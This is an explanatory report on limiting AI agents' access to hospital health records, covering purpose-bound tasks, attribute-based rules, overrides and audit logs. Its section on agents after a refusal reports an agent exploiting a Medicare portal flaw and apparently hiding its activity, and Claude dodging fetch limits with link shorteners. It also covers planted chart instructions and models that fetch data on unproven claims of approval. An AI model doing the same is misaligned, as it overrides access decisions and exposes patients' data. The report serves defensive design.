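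The hospital can use a copy of the EHR to test whether the agent keeps patients' information separate. It puts an unusual invented phrase into one fictional patient's notes and has the agent draft that patient's summary, followed by another patient's. If the phrase appears in the second draft or in anything the agent has saved, the separation has failed.

### Tasks that need many patients

An agent limited to current patients can't do some useful tasks. For example, it can't find everyone who is overdue for a follow-up scan, because many of those people have had no contact with the hospital for months.

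Staff run into the same difficulty. At the hospital Hystad studied, the most common reason for self-granted access was internal control or quality assurance, which accounted for about 30% of cases. These tasks may benefit patients, but they don't depend on a relationship with any particular patient. Some rules exclude such tasks. *NDSA GP Connect* (2023), an agreement on sharing records from English family doctors, classes ranking patients by risk as indirect care and bars the use of GP Connect for it.

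The hospital should give the search for overdue scans to a separate agent, so that the discharge-summary agent keeps its narrow limits. It can then divide the work so that each step uses as little information as possible:

1. An ordinary database query picks out patients with an imaging report from the past two years.
2. A language model reads each patient's reports in a separate process. It returns only whether the radiologist recommended another scan and, if so, by what date.
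3. Ordinary software compares those dates with the scans that patients have had since, and lists the people who are overdue.
4. A doctor reviews the list and records a decision to follow up each patient who needs a scan. As in Norway, that decision opens the patient's chart to the staff who will arrange it.

Suppose 60,000 patients have a recent report, 3,000 of them were recommended another scan, and 400 of those are overdue for it. The model reads a few reports for each of the 60,000 patients instead of 400,000 complete records, and the doctor sees 400 names. A planted instruction in one report can at worst corrupt that patient's result, because the process that reads it has no access to anyone else's. If the EHR stores recommended scans as structured data, a database query can do the whole search without a language model.

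This agent needs a system-level scope because no doctor has selected a patient for it. The hospital can limit the scope to imaging reports and activate the agent's key only while the search is running, but anyone who stole the key during a run could still read 60,000 people's reports. The hospital should protect this agent more carefully than one that works on a single ward, and run it only as often as the follow-up staff can act on the results.

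Most people whose records such an agent reads will not benefit from it, as with Stanford's hospice screening. The hospital has to judge whether helping a few patients justifies reading everyone else's records, and it can't settle that by checking for a treatment relationship.

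## Tying access to a purpose

A ward nurse may open a patient's chart to check when his next dose is due. If she opens it again that evening because a friend wants gossip, or because a lawyer has asked about his injuries, she still has the right role and he is still on her ward. Checks on role and treatment relationship can't catch the change in her reason, so privacy rules add a third test, purpose of use. This test is hard to enforce because the EHR can record a reason but can't verify it.

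The discharge-summary agent could open the right patient's record for the right reason and still read far more than a summary needs. The purpose of access should therefore also determine how much of the chart an agent may read.

### The minimum necessary rule

In the US, the minimum necessary standard in HIPAA's privacy rule requires a hospital to make "reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the "minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (Code of Federal Regulations, section 164.502(b), 2005). The standard applies when the hospital uses information internally, discloses it to someone outside or requests it from another organization. Exceptions include "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment," information that goes to the patient and anything the patient has authorized.

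The first exception, often shortened to "treatment is exempt," covers only disclosures and requests. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirms in *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* that the standard applies when a hospital uses its own records for treatment. But in the same answer, HHS gives hospitals substantial discretion and lets them adopt role-based policies that open entire medical records to staff who treat patients.

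The effect on an agent depends on what it is doing:

| What the agent does | Does the standard apply? | Limit on how much it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a ward patient's chart to draft a discharge summary | Yes, as an internal use | Whatever the hospital's policy sets, which may be the whole chart |
| Requests the patient's records from another hospital for treatment | No | None under this standard |
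| Reads old summaries to assess how well doctors write them | Yes, because this isn't treatment | What the assessment needs |

The law therefore sets no fixed cap on what the drafting agent may read. This matters more for an agent than for a doctor, who opens only a small share of the chart, so the hospital has to set the limit itself. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) suggests that an agent should make a tool call only if the task requires the information. It presents this as a stricter rule than HIPAA's, which a hospital may choose to impose.

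### False claims of treatment

The treatment exception also gives outsiders a reason to misstate their purpose. American hospitals exchange records through national frameworks such as Carequality and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). A company that states "treatment" as its purpose when requesting a record passes the purpose test and avoids the minimum necessary limit. The hospital that sends the record can't see what the company does with it.

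This weakness is central to a lawsuit that Epic, three health systems and the health IT provider OCHIN filed in January 2026 against Health Gorilla, which connects companies to the frameworks, and several of its clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to provide treatment, then used them for other purposes, such as marketing them to lawyers looking for clients. The complaint describes shell companies, fake provider numbers and useless documents sent to make it look as if patients were receiving care. The plaintiffs also allege that one client, RavillaMed, took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October from hospitals and clinics that use Epic, but sent far fewer back. Epic considers this pattern unusual for a company that actually treats patients.

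Health Gorilla denies the allegations and says it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of the concerns. It accuses Epic of using the courts to deter competitors. *Health Gorilla Asks Court to Dismiss Epic Lawsuit* (Wicklund, 2026) reports that the company based its motion to dismiss partly on having no actual knowledge of wrongdoing. Epic replied that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why its clients were taking the records. Another defendant, LlamaLab, says it helps injured people retrieve records for their legal cases, has never misused patient data and has no connection to the other defendants.

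In March, GuardDog Telehealth became the first defendant to concede. MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026) quotes its admission that it had planned to provide remote care but spent its entire existence requesting and summarizing records and providing them to law firms. The resulting judgment bars it from obtaining records through Carequality and orders it to delete those it has, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). Days after the admission, GuardDog's co-owner said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that its services had been for treatment, whether or not the patient had hired a law firm. If a company can describe the same requests in both ways within a month, a hospital can learn very little from the word "treatment" on a request.

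Even the requester's name may be unreliable. Epic accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving over 100,000 records, but dropped the claims in June. SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the case as pending, so the allegations against Health Gorilla and the remaining defendants are unproven.

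Epic had a similar dispute with Particle Health, a startup whose clients also requested records through Carequality. Carequality found that some of these clients had requested records for purposes other than treatment, and it put Particle on a corrective action plan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. Particle sued Epic in 2024, arguing that Epic was using its market power to crush competition in tools for insurers. In September 2025, a judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but let three antitrust claims and one about interference with a contract proceed, Healthcare Dive reported. An Epic spokesperson pointed out that the court had called the corrective plan "entirely reasonable." Epic could be right about false claims of treatment and still have broken competition law.

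In June 2026, the federal health IT regulator responded by awarding a new contract for overseeing TEFCA's data-sharing rules, according to *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026). Oversight may deter false claims about a request's purpose, but a hospital still has to decide whether to answer a request before anyone has investigated it.

### Taking the purpose from a task

A hospital could ask each agent user to type a purpose, but the EHR would have no better way to check it than Carequality has. A typed purpose may be even riskier with an agent because the model may act on it.

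Lee and colleagues tested this in 374,000 trials with five models, nine clinical tasks and 100 invented patients. Some tasks needed only clinical information, while others also needed direct identifiers, which the models could get from a separate tool. The models worked under one of four policies on using identifiers, from weak to strict. Under the three stricter policies, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus fetched identifiers needlessly in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply asked for the task. When the user claimed, without evidence, that the workflow had approval, the rate rose to between 43% and 76%.

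The other two models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers it didn't need, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two weakest policies. But Claude Opus 4.8 was sometimes too cautious. Under the second-strictest policy, it skipped 15.4% of the calls its tasks required.

A model's final answer often didn't show what it had read. Lee and colleagues planted a unique string among each patient's identifiers and checked whether it appeared in the answer. Under the strictest policy, the string was missing from the answer after 48% to 93% of the three weaker models' calls to the identifier tool. A doctor who checks only the agent's draft would miss much of this unnecessary access.

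A hospital can avoid relying on anyone's stated purpose by taking it from a task that its own system has issued. For the discharge-summary agent, this could work as follows:

1. A doctor records in the EHR that a patient is ready to leave.
2. The EHR creates a task with a number, a patient, a type ("discharge summary"), a purpose ("treatment") and an expiry time.
3. The doctor opens the task and asks for a draft. She doesn't type a purpose.
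4. The server that issues tokens puts the task number in the agent's token.
5. On every tool call, the EHR looks up the task and checks whether that type of task needs the requested information.
6. When the doctor signs the summary, the EHR closes the task and refuses any later call that uses its number.

The EHR reads the purpose from the task and ignores anything the model writes about it, so text in the chart can't change the purpose. A user also can't widen the agent's access by claiming that someone approved it.

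Lee and colleagues tried a similar check on calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed. A fixed rule based on the type of task blocked all 1,356 unnecessary calls and allowed all 3,832 necessary ones. The perfect score was inevitable because the rule used the same labels that the researchers used to score the calls. The result still shows that a hospital doesn't need a model for this check if it knows the type of task and has decided what that type requires. Claude Opus 4.8, applying the same criterion, blocked every unnecessary call but also 0.6% of the necessary ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro checked its own calls, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones.

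A general chat tool such as Stanford's ChatEHR is harder to limit in this way, since a doctor may ask it anything about a patient. The system then has to infer the purpose from the doctor's question, as Li and colleagues propose. A model may be the only practical way to do this, but it can make mistakes, and if an outside company runs it, that company may have to handle patient data.

People can also misuse access tied to an issued task. A doctor could falsely mark a patient as ready to leave in order to get a summary, although her colleagues on the ward would probably notice. She could also request a summary for a good reason and later send it to a lawyer, because the task controls only what the agent collects, not what people do with the result.

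### The combined decision rule

An EHR can decide on a request using attribute-based access control (ABAC), which applies a rule to facts about the requester, the data and the situation. The requester's role is one of those facts, whereas RBAC relies on roles alone.

For the discharge-summary agent, the rule has three conditions. As before, U is the set of actions open to the doctor and A is the set open to the agent. Suppose the agent requests action a on information of category c about patient p, using a token for an open task k. If pₖ is the task's patient and Cₖ is the set of categories that the task needs, then the EHR allows the request only if:

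a ∈ U ∩ A, and p = pₖ, and c ∈ Cₖ

A request is refused unless it meets all three conditions: the role permits the action, the patient is in context, and the information fits the task. The limits on argument values, such as the cap of five older notes, still apply.

Suppose that a patient is going home after a hip replacement and the agent makes three requests while drafting his summary:

| Request | Role permits the action | Patient is in context | Category fits the task | Decision |
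|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read his lab results from this stay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read the surgical notes of a patient on another ward | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read his psychiatric note from eight years ago | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

The first request is routine. The second might come from a planted instruction or a mistyped patient number, and the EHR denies it either way.

The third request makes the category condition necessary. The agent may read up to five older notes, and this note belongs to the right patient, so the other two conditions would allow the request. The note might contain details of a suicide attempt that the patient's physiotherapist doesn't need to know, and the agent might include them in a summary that she will read. HIPAA's privacy rule gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record. An ordinary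 psychiatric note in the chart doesn't qualify, so the hospital has to decide whether the agent may read it.

If a psychiatrist saw the patient during this stay, the next doctor needs to know what she recommended, so a complete ban on psychiatric notes would be too crude. An ABAC rule can allow for this by adding psychiatric notes to Cₖ only if the stay included a psychiatric consultation. The rule can also depend on the date of the notes, so that the agent gets this month's but not those from eight years ago.

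Such a rule can withhold only the information that the data's labels identify. If the EHR labels notes by the department that wrote them, a psychiatrist's note about a suicide attempt is easy to identify. A family doctor's letter about the same attempt may carry no special label, in which case the rule would let the agent read it. The hospital can check for this by sampling notes that the rule allows and counting how many contain information it was meant to withhold.

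The EHR has options besides allowing or refusing a request. Tallam lists six, including narrowing what the agent may do and escalating the decision to a person. For the old psychiatric note, the EHR could return only the recorded drug reactions. This would work well if the EHR stores them separately. If they appear only in the text of the note, a model has to find them and might miss one.

### A test on discharge summaries

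*A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*, by Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), reports what is probably the largest test so far of an ABAC design for medical agents. The test used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital, and ran the system 107,800 times.

The design combines attribute-based access control with two kinds of redaction and a tamper-resistant log. One kind looks for text in a fixed format, such as a phone number. The other uses BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, which can recognize a name from the words around it. The system redacts text before the main model reads it and again after the model answers, so the second pass can catch details the first missed.

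Tripathi and colleagues measured how much protected information the system exposed in line with its policy, how much leaked despite the redaction, and how useful the output was for clinical work. They varied what users could see and removed parts of the system to test what each contributed. They report that the layers together substantially reduced exposure, that the output stayed useful for authorized roles, and that the system resisted prompt injection. Their abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so a hospital couldn't tell from it whether the system leaks one name in ten or one in ten thousand.

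The data also limits what the test can show. MIMIC-IV's creators removed patients' identifying details before releasing the records, so researchers have to insert invented ones to test redaction. *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, used the language model Llama 3.2 to fill the gaps. Invented names may be easier to find than the names in real records, which include misspellings, nicknames and those of relatives mentioned in passing.

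More importantly, the hospital needs to know whether the discharge-summary agent can do its job without reading unrelated parts of a patient's history. Hiding identifiers doesn't address this. It conceals who the patient is, but the draft is for a named patient's record, and the doctor already knows who he is. Finished discharge summaries are a poor test of what the agent needs to read because a doctor has already chosen what to include. The experiment is good evidence that ABAC and redaction can work together at scale, but it doesn't show whether a hospital has chosen the right categories for a task.

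### The risk of leaving something out

The main argument against narrow access is that it could harm the patient. Suppose the old psychiatric note says that an antipsychotic once gave him tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that can be permanent, and nobody added this to his problem list. He is now going home with metoclopramide, a common nausea drug that can cause the same disorder and is unsafe for people who have had it. An agent that could read the note might have warned the doctor. Supporters of broader access can also argue that the patient would lose little privacy, because the doctor who requested the summary may be allowed to read the note anyway.

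This objection is serious, and hospitals accept similar reasoning when they give doctors access to whole charts. But a doctor who reads an old psychiatric note can use its one relevant fact and keep the rest to herself, whereas an agent may copy too much into the draft. Reading more also exposes the agent to more text that could contain a planted instruction. Narrow limits on the agent don't stop the doctor from opening the note herself, although she may be less likely to look if the draft seems complete.

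There is little direct evidence on how much an agent loses when it can't read the whole chart. The closest comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared how complete the three weaker models' answers were when they did and didn't fetch unneeded identifiers. On a four-point scale, answers scored between 0.002 and 0.137 points lower on average when the model had fetched the identifiers, differences small enough to be due to chance. The results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.15 points for any of the models. However, the two models that rescored a sample of the answers often disagreed, and the trials in which a model fetched identifiers may have differed in other ways.

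The result also concerns only identifiers. A patient's name and address rarely affect what drug he should take, but his medical history often does. The best-performing model in PhysicianBench may have succeeded partly because it explored the record more deeply, so a hospital shouldn't assume that limits on clinical history are as harmless as limits on identifiers.

The hospital can reduce the risk by giving the agent every patient's list of allergies and drug reactions, whichever department recorded them. The agent would then see the tardive dyskinesia if someone had entered it on the list. To measure what the agent misses when facts appear only in old notes, the hospital can have it draft summaries for 300 past discharges twice, once with narrow access and once with the full chart. Doctors can then look for facts that appear only in the second version and would have changed the patient's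 care.

If the doctors found no important omissions, the true rate would probably still be anywhere from zero to 1%. (When an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n.) The ward discharges about 2,190 patients a year, so a 1% rate would affect about 22. The hospital might want a larger trial before accepting that risk. If the doctors found important omissions and most came from one kind of note, the hospital could add that category to the task and keep the other limits.

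## Handling refusals and emergencies

With these limits in place, the EHR will sometimes deny the discharge-summary agent a record the doctor needs, such as the old psychiatric note that mentions tardive dyskinesia. The EHR also wrongly denies access to staff at times, and hospitals usually let them override it. Staff have a reason not to misuse the override, because it is logged under their names and they can lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, so the hospital has to decide separately what it may do after a refusal.

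### How break-the-glass works

The name refers to fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break but nobody can break unnoticed. Suppose a doctor runs to help a patient who has collapsed on another ward. A typical override works as follows:

1. The EHR refuses to open the record because it finds no treatment relationship between the doctor and the patient.
2. It warns her that she is outside the patient's care team and that the hospital may review her access.
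3. She picks a reason from a list or types one, and may have to enter her password again.
4. The EHR opens the record for a limited time.
5. It flags the access in the audit log so that someone can check later whether the reason was true.

Some EHRs add further safeguards. Hystad describes systems that open only one part of the record at a time, so the doctor has to repeat the override to see another. A hospital that uses DIPS can keep staff on general wards out of certain psychiatric documents, even in an emergency.

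HIPAA's security rule requires American hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. Each hospital chooses the method, such as break-the-glass access or a few reserved emergency accounts. A hospital can comply by giving its clinicians emergency access, without giving any program an override.

Norwegian rules also require hospitals to check overrides afterwards for abuse and to follow up clear misuse as a data breach, as Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*.

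### When exceptions become routine

Reviewers can check every override only if staff rarely need one. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose EHR relied heavily on overrides. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were ready-made or uninformative.

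Norwegian hospitals have one override for emergencies and another for ordinary work that nobody foresaw when writing the access rules. Hystad, citing Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), reports that staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the ordinary override 54,096 times in one month, or in 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times, about once for every 800 ordinary ones. At five minutes each, reviewing a month's ordinary overrides would take about 4,500 hours, or full-time work for about 28 people.

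Frequent overrides also made the reasons staff gave less meaningful. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. According to Hystad, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason. When researchers interviewed 17 heavy users, about half called the step irritating and the rest said you get used to it.

Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 audit of four hospital trusts by Norway's national audit office, describes similar problems. The ready-made reasons didn't suit the staff's work, and the EHR accepted any word or character as a reason. No trust systematically checked its log on its own initiative. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's override also opened the record to other staff in both general and psychiatric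 care for 24 hours.

These figures are old and come from one country. Override rates are probably lower in hospitals that give staff broader access. But the Norwegian experience shows that when access rules don't fit the work, staff learn to click through the warning, and the few improper overrides are hard to find among thousands of proper ones. Røstad and Edsberg did find one good use for the informative reasons, identifying ordinary tasks that the rules were blocking. A hospital can then change the rules so that those tasks no longer need an override.

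### Whether an agent should have an override

The main argument for giving an agent an override is that delay can harm patients. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department and an agent tries to prepare his chart, but the EHR refuses it access because nobody has registered him yet. The doctors and nurses are busy keeping him alive. An agent with an override could tell them within seconds that he is allergic to penicillin.

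Surveys of staff suggest that access controls get in the way of care. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said that lack of access had kept them from doing tasks. In another survey, a quarter of 206 hospital workers said they had not checked a patient's record before providing care. Slow logins may explain some of that result, so it isn't clear how much an override would have helped.

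The argument is much weaker for the discharge-summary agent. Its drafts are rarely urgent, and the doctor waiting for each one can open the record herself. Hystad points out that most safety-critical systems, such as those for railway signaling and banking, deny access when in doubt, whereas hospital systems allow it. The hospital can use the stricter default for this agent.

An override also restrains an agent less than it restrains a person. A nurse about to open her neighbor's chart sees a warning, has to invent a reason, and knows that her name will be next to it. Some staff even leave information unread that they should read, because the log would show that they had opened it. In the survey of 395, 5.1% said they had done this at least once. In a survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way.

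Having to enter a reason for an override gives a person time to reconsider, but for a model it would be just another tool call. The model can write a reason in a second or two, and it faces no penalty if the reason is false. Telling the model that the hospital reviews overrides might change its behavior, but the hospital shouldn't count on that.

A model's reasons would also be harder to review. A reviewer can see at once that "x" is a worthless reason, but a model would probably give a fluent and specific one every time, even if it had misunderstood the task or was following a planted instruction. In Lee and colleagues' trials, three of the models fetched unneeded identifiers far more often when a user merely claimed to have approval. Similar text in a chart might lead a model to treat a situation as an emergency.

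Finally, the ward list and the patient-level token limit the agent to one patient's records at a time, but an override would again give it access to the records of all 400,000. The hospital should therefore not let the agent override refusals on its own authority.

### Three designs

The hospital still needs a way to get missing information to the doctor. It can make the EHR's refusals final for the agent, let the supervising clinician override them, or approve a small set of emergency information in advance.

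If refusals are final, the doctor opens the record under her own login, uses break-the-glass emergency access if she has to, and adds what she finds to the draft. The agent never sees the information. This is the simplest design and the hardest to abuse, but it works only if the doctor knows something is missing.

A clinician's override lets a doctor approve an agent's request to read one particular item. For example, a newborn's discharge summary may need the mother's infection results, which are in the mother's record. The request should appear in the EHR's window and name the patient, the information and the rule that blocked access. It should leave out the agent's argument for access, since planted text may have influenced it. If the doctor agrees, she gives a reason under her own name, and the EHR issues a token for that item that expires when the task ends. She can't use this override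 to share a record she isn't allowed to open, or to let the agent place orders.

This design works only if refusals are rare. If the agent's permitted categories are too narrow, the doctor could see several prompts a day and start approving them without thinking, much as the Norwegian staff clicked through their warnings.

A pre-approved emergency set lets the agent read a short list of essential facts without asking anyone. England's Summary Care Record, which contains medications, allergies and bad reactions to drugs, is a good model for the list. When a clerk registers a patient as an emergency, the EHR would open the list to an agent in the emergency department, for that patient only. The trigger has to be something the agent can't create, or it could declare an emergency itself.

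| Design | Who sees the missing information | Work for the doctor | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | The doctor | Finds the information and adds it by hand | She overlooks the gap | Drafting and other work that can wait |
| Override by the supervising clinician | The doctor and the agent | Reads a request and gives a reason | She approves without reading | Occasional needs that the rules can't foresee |
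| Pre-approved emergency set | The agent, and whoever reads its output | None | The list lacks a vital fact, or someone registers a false emergency | Emergency departments |

The discharge-summary agent should start with no override. It can already read its patients' allergies and current drugs, so an emergency set of records would add little. If doctors often have to look up the same kind of information by hand, the hospital can add that category to what the agent may read for the task and reserve the clinician's override for needs too unusual for a rule.

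### What agents have done when refused

All three designs assume that a refusal keeps the agent from getting the information some other way. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation ran into restrictions on Australian government websites and kept looking for other routes. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

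Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. Around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time (still June 18 in the United States, the date some reports give), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent exploited a flaw in the portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

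*OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agent also interacted with the websites of Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer." Bettelheim cites a more worrying claim by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity.

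On September 10, almost three months after the incident, OpenAI informed the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials." Albanese said two weeks later that investigators believed no personal information had been accessed so far, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). This is probably partly because the portal contained what Albanese described as non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures. An agent that behaved the same way on a hospital's network might have found patients' charts.

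Anthropic has observed similar but milder behavior in its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups the cases into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
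- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

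The link-shortening cases are probably the most relevant to a hospital, because Claude got around a tool's limit without needing a different tool. If the EHR refuses the discharge-summary agent a psychiatric note, the agent might search an index for the same text or ask the pharmacy agent why the patient once took an antipsychotic. A system with no record of the refusal could treat either request as harmless.

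These incidents are weak evidence of how often a hospital agent would do this. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs, so such behavior may be rare. The agents in these cases could also reach outside websites, whereas the discharge-summary agent has six narrow tools. The hospital should still plan for an agent that keeps trying, because blocking every route is fairly easy when there are so few.

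### What the agent should do after a refusal

The hospital can build a procedure for refusals into the software around the agent:

1. **Stop.** The agent gives up on the information it requested. The software enforces this by refusing any further request for the same information during that task, whichever tool or other agent it comes through.
2. **Record.** The EHR logs what the agent requested and which condition the request failed. The agent can't write or edit this entry.
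3. **Tell the clinician.** The EHR notifies the doctor who asked for the draft, in her own window, so that the message doesn't depend on the agent.
4. **Continue with the gap stated.** The agent finishes the rest of the draft and marks where information is missing.

The agent must be able to tell a refusal from a technical fault. Web-based systems normally return code 403 when they refuse a request and 503 when they are temporarily unavailable. The agent may try again after a 503, but not after a 403. If the EHR returns the same vague error for both, the agent will either give up whenever the network is slow or keep repeating requests that the EHR has refused.

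Not every refusal should lead to step 4. An agent that requests a psychiatric note may be trying to write a better summary, but an agent that tries to order a drug has no good reason to do so. The right response depends on which condition the request failed:

| What the EHR refused | Likely cause | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A draft for a patient who is missing from the ward list | A registration error | The doctor corrects the registration or writes the summary herself |
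| A category of information outside the task | A rule that is too narrow, or an agent that reads too widely | The agent continues and states the gap |
| Another patient's record | A wrong patient number or a planted instruction | The software stops the task and alerts the security team |
| An action outside the agent's role, such as ordering a drug | A model error or a planted instruction | The software stops the task and alerts the security team |

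The task should also stop if the agent tries a second time to get information it was refused. In guidance published a month after the Medicare incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

The draft should say only that some older notes were unavailable, because it may reach people who shouldn't know what the EHR withheld. If the draft for the man with the hip replacement says that the EHR withheld a psychiatric note, and the doctor forgets to delete the sentence, his physiotherapist will learn that he has a psychiatric history. The doctor can see the details in the EHR's notification, if her own permissions allow it. The EHR can also prevent her from signing until she has added the missing information or confirmed that the summary is safe without it.

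The agent should stop when missing information makes it too dangerous to continue. If it can't read the list of allergies or current drugs, it should produce no draft, because a summary that looks finished could lead the next doctor to prescribe something harmful. The agent must also never fill a gap with a guess. If it writes "No known allergies" because it couldn't open the list, it is making a medical claim that could be fatal.

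The hospital can test the procedure in a copy of the EHR with fictional patients. It blocks one older note for each patient, has the agent write 100 drafts, and counts how many drafts state the gap and how many runs include another attempt to get the information. Each blocked note should contain an invented fact that appears nowhere in the permitted part of the chart. If that fact turns up in a draft, the agent has found a route to the blocked information that the hospital missed.

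## Recording what the agent did

The audit log should record both the accesses that the EHR allows and the refusals described above, because the hospital will have little other evidence if it later suspects misuse. A log designed for staff can identify a nurse who opened her neighbor's chart, and someone can then ask her why. An agent can't reliably explain its reasons, so its log has to contain more information than a staff log.

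### What a hospital's log contains

Li and colleagues published sample rows from an Epic log, with codes in place of names. Five of them are shown here:

| Worker | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Flowsheets data saved | April 5, 2020, 2:14:25 |
| A | 1 | Chart review medications tab selected | April 5, 2020, 2:22:23 |
| B | 2 | Snapshot report viewed | December 3, 2020, 6:33:11 |
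| B | 2 | Chart review notes | December 3, 2020, 6:34:41 |
| B | 2 | Chart review results | December 3, 2020, 6:37:33 |

Logs like this grow quickly. The newborn intensive care unit that Li and colleagues studied produced 2.8 million rows in four months, or about 7,400 per patient.

The rows record precisely who acted and when, but give little detail about what the person saw. One row shows that Worker B opened the notes at 6:34, but not which notes or what they contained. The times can also mislead. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues point out in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (2022) that a log overstates a doctor's EHR use if she walks away with a session open, and may understate it if she has several windows open at once.

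### Standard log formats

EHR suppliers name actions in their own ways, so hospitals that combine logs from several systems need a common format. FHIR has one called AuditEvent. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes it as a record of who, what, where, when and why. These are its main fields, with the values they might hold when the discharge-summary agent reads a note:

| Field | What it holds | Required? | Example |
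|---|---|---|---|
| code | The specific type of event | Yes | Read |
| recorded | When the system logged the event | Yes | 2:10:07 p.m. |
| agent | Each person, program or device that took part | Yes, at least one | The ward doctor and the AI agent |
| source | The system that reported the event | Yes | The EHR |
| outcome | Whether the event succeeded | No | Success |
| patient | Whose data the event involved | No | Patient 20417 |
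| authorization | The purpose of use | No | Treatment |
| basedOn | The order or task behind the event | No | Task 88231 |
| entity | The data involved, including any search terms | No | Note 5523 |

In this format, "agent" means any participant, including a human. Only four fields are required, so an entry can be valid without naming the patient.

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organization that specifies how to apply health data standards, has narrowed some of these options. Its *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* defines separate patterns for creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching data, each with a version that must name the patient. It also explains how to copy details from an OAuth token into the log. The user's ID goes in one agent entry and the app's ID in another, so a hospital can already record both the doctor and the AI agent in a standard way. But the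 mapping leaves out the token's scope, so a reviewer who wants to know how much the token allowed has to look that up elsewhere using the token's ID.

HL7 expects both the program that makes a request and the server that answers it to log the event. A mismatch between the two logs can reveal a problem. For example, if the EHR logs a read under the discharge-summary agent's name but the agent's own software has no matching entry, someone else may be using the agent's key. IHE recommends recording the same request number in both logs so that a reviewer can match the entries.

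### What the law requires

US law requires hospitals to keep audit logs but specifies little about what the logs must contain. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of HIPAA's security rule, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. It also requires them to limit access to the "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, so an AI agent needs access rights of its own, whether or not it counts as a user.

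In January 2025, the US health department (HHS) proposed a major revision of the rule. One new standard, for audit trails and system logs, would require hospitals to deploy technology that records and identifies activity in their systems (ArentFox Schiff, *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*). HHS estimated that the whole revision would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and that more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw it.

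The department has since reclassified the rule as a long-term action and moved the planned date for its final version from May 2026 to July 2027. Hospitals would have 240 days to comply once the rule is final, so any new logging duty is unlikely to apply before early 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones.

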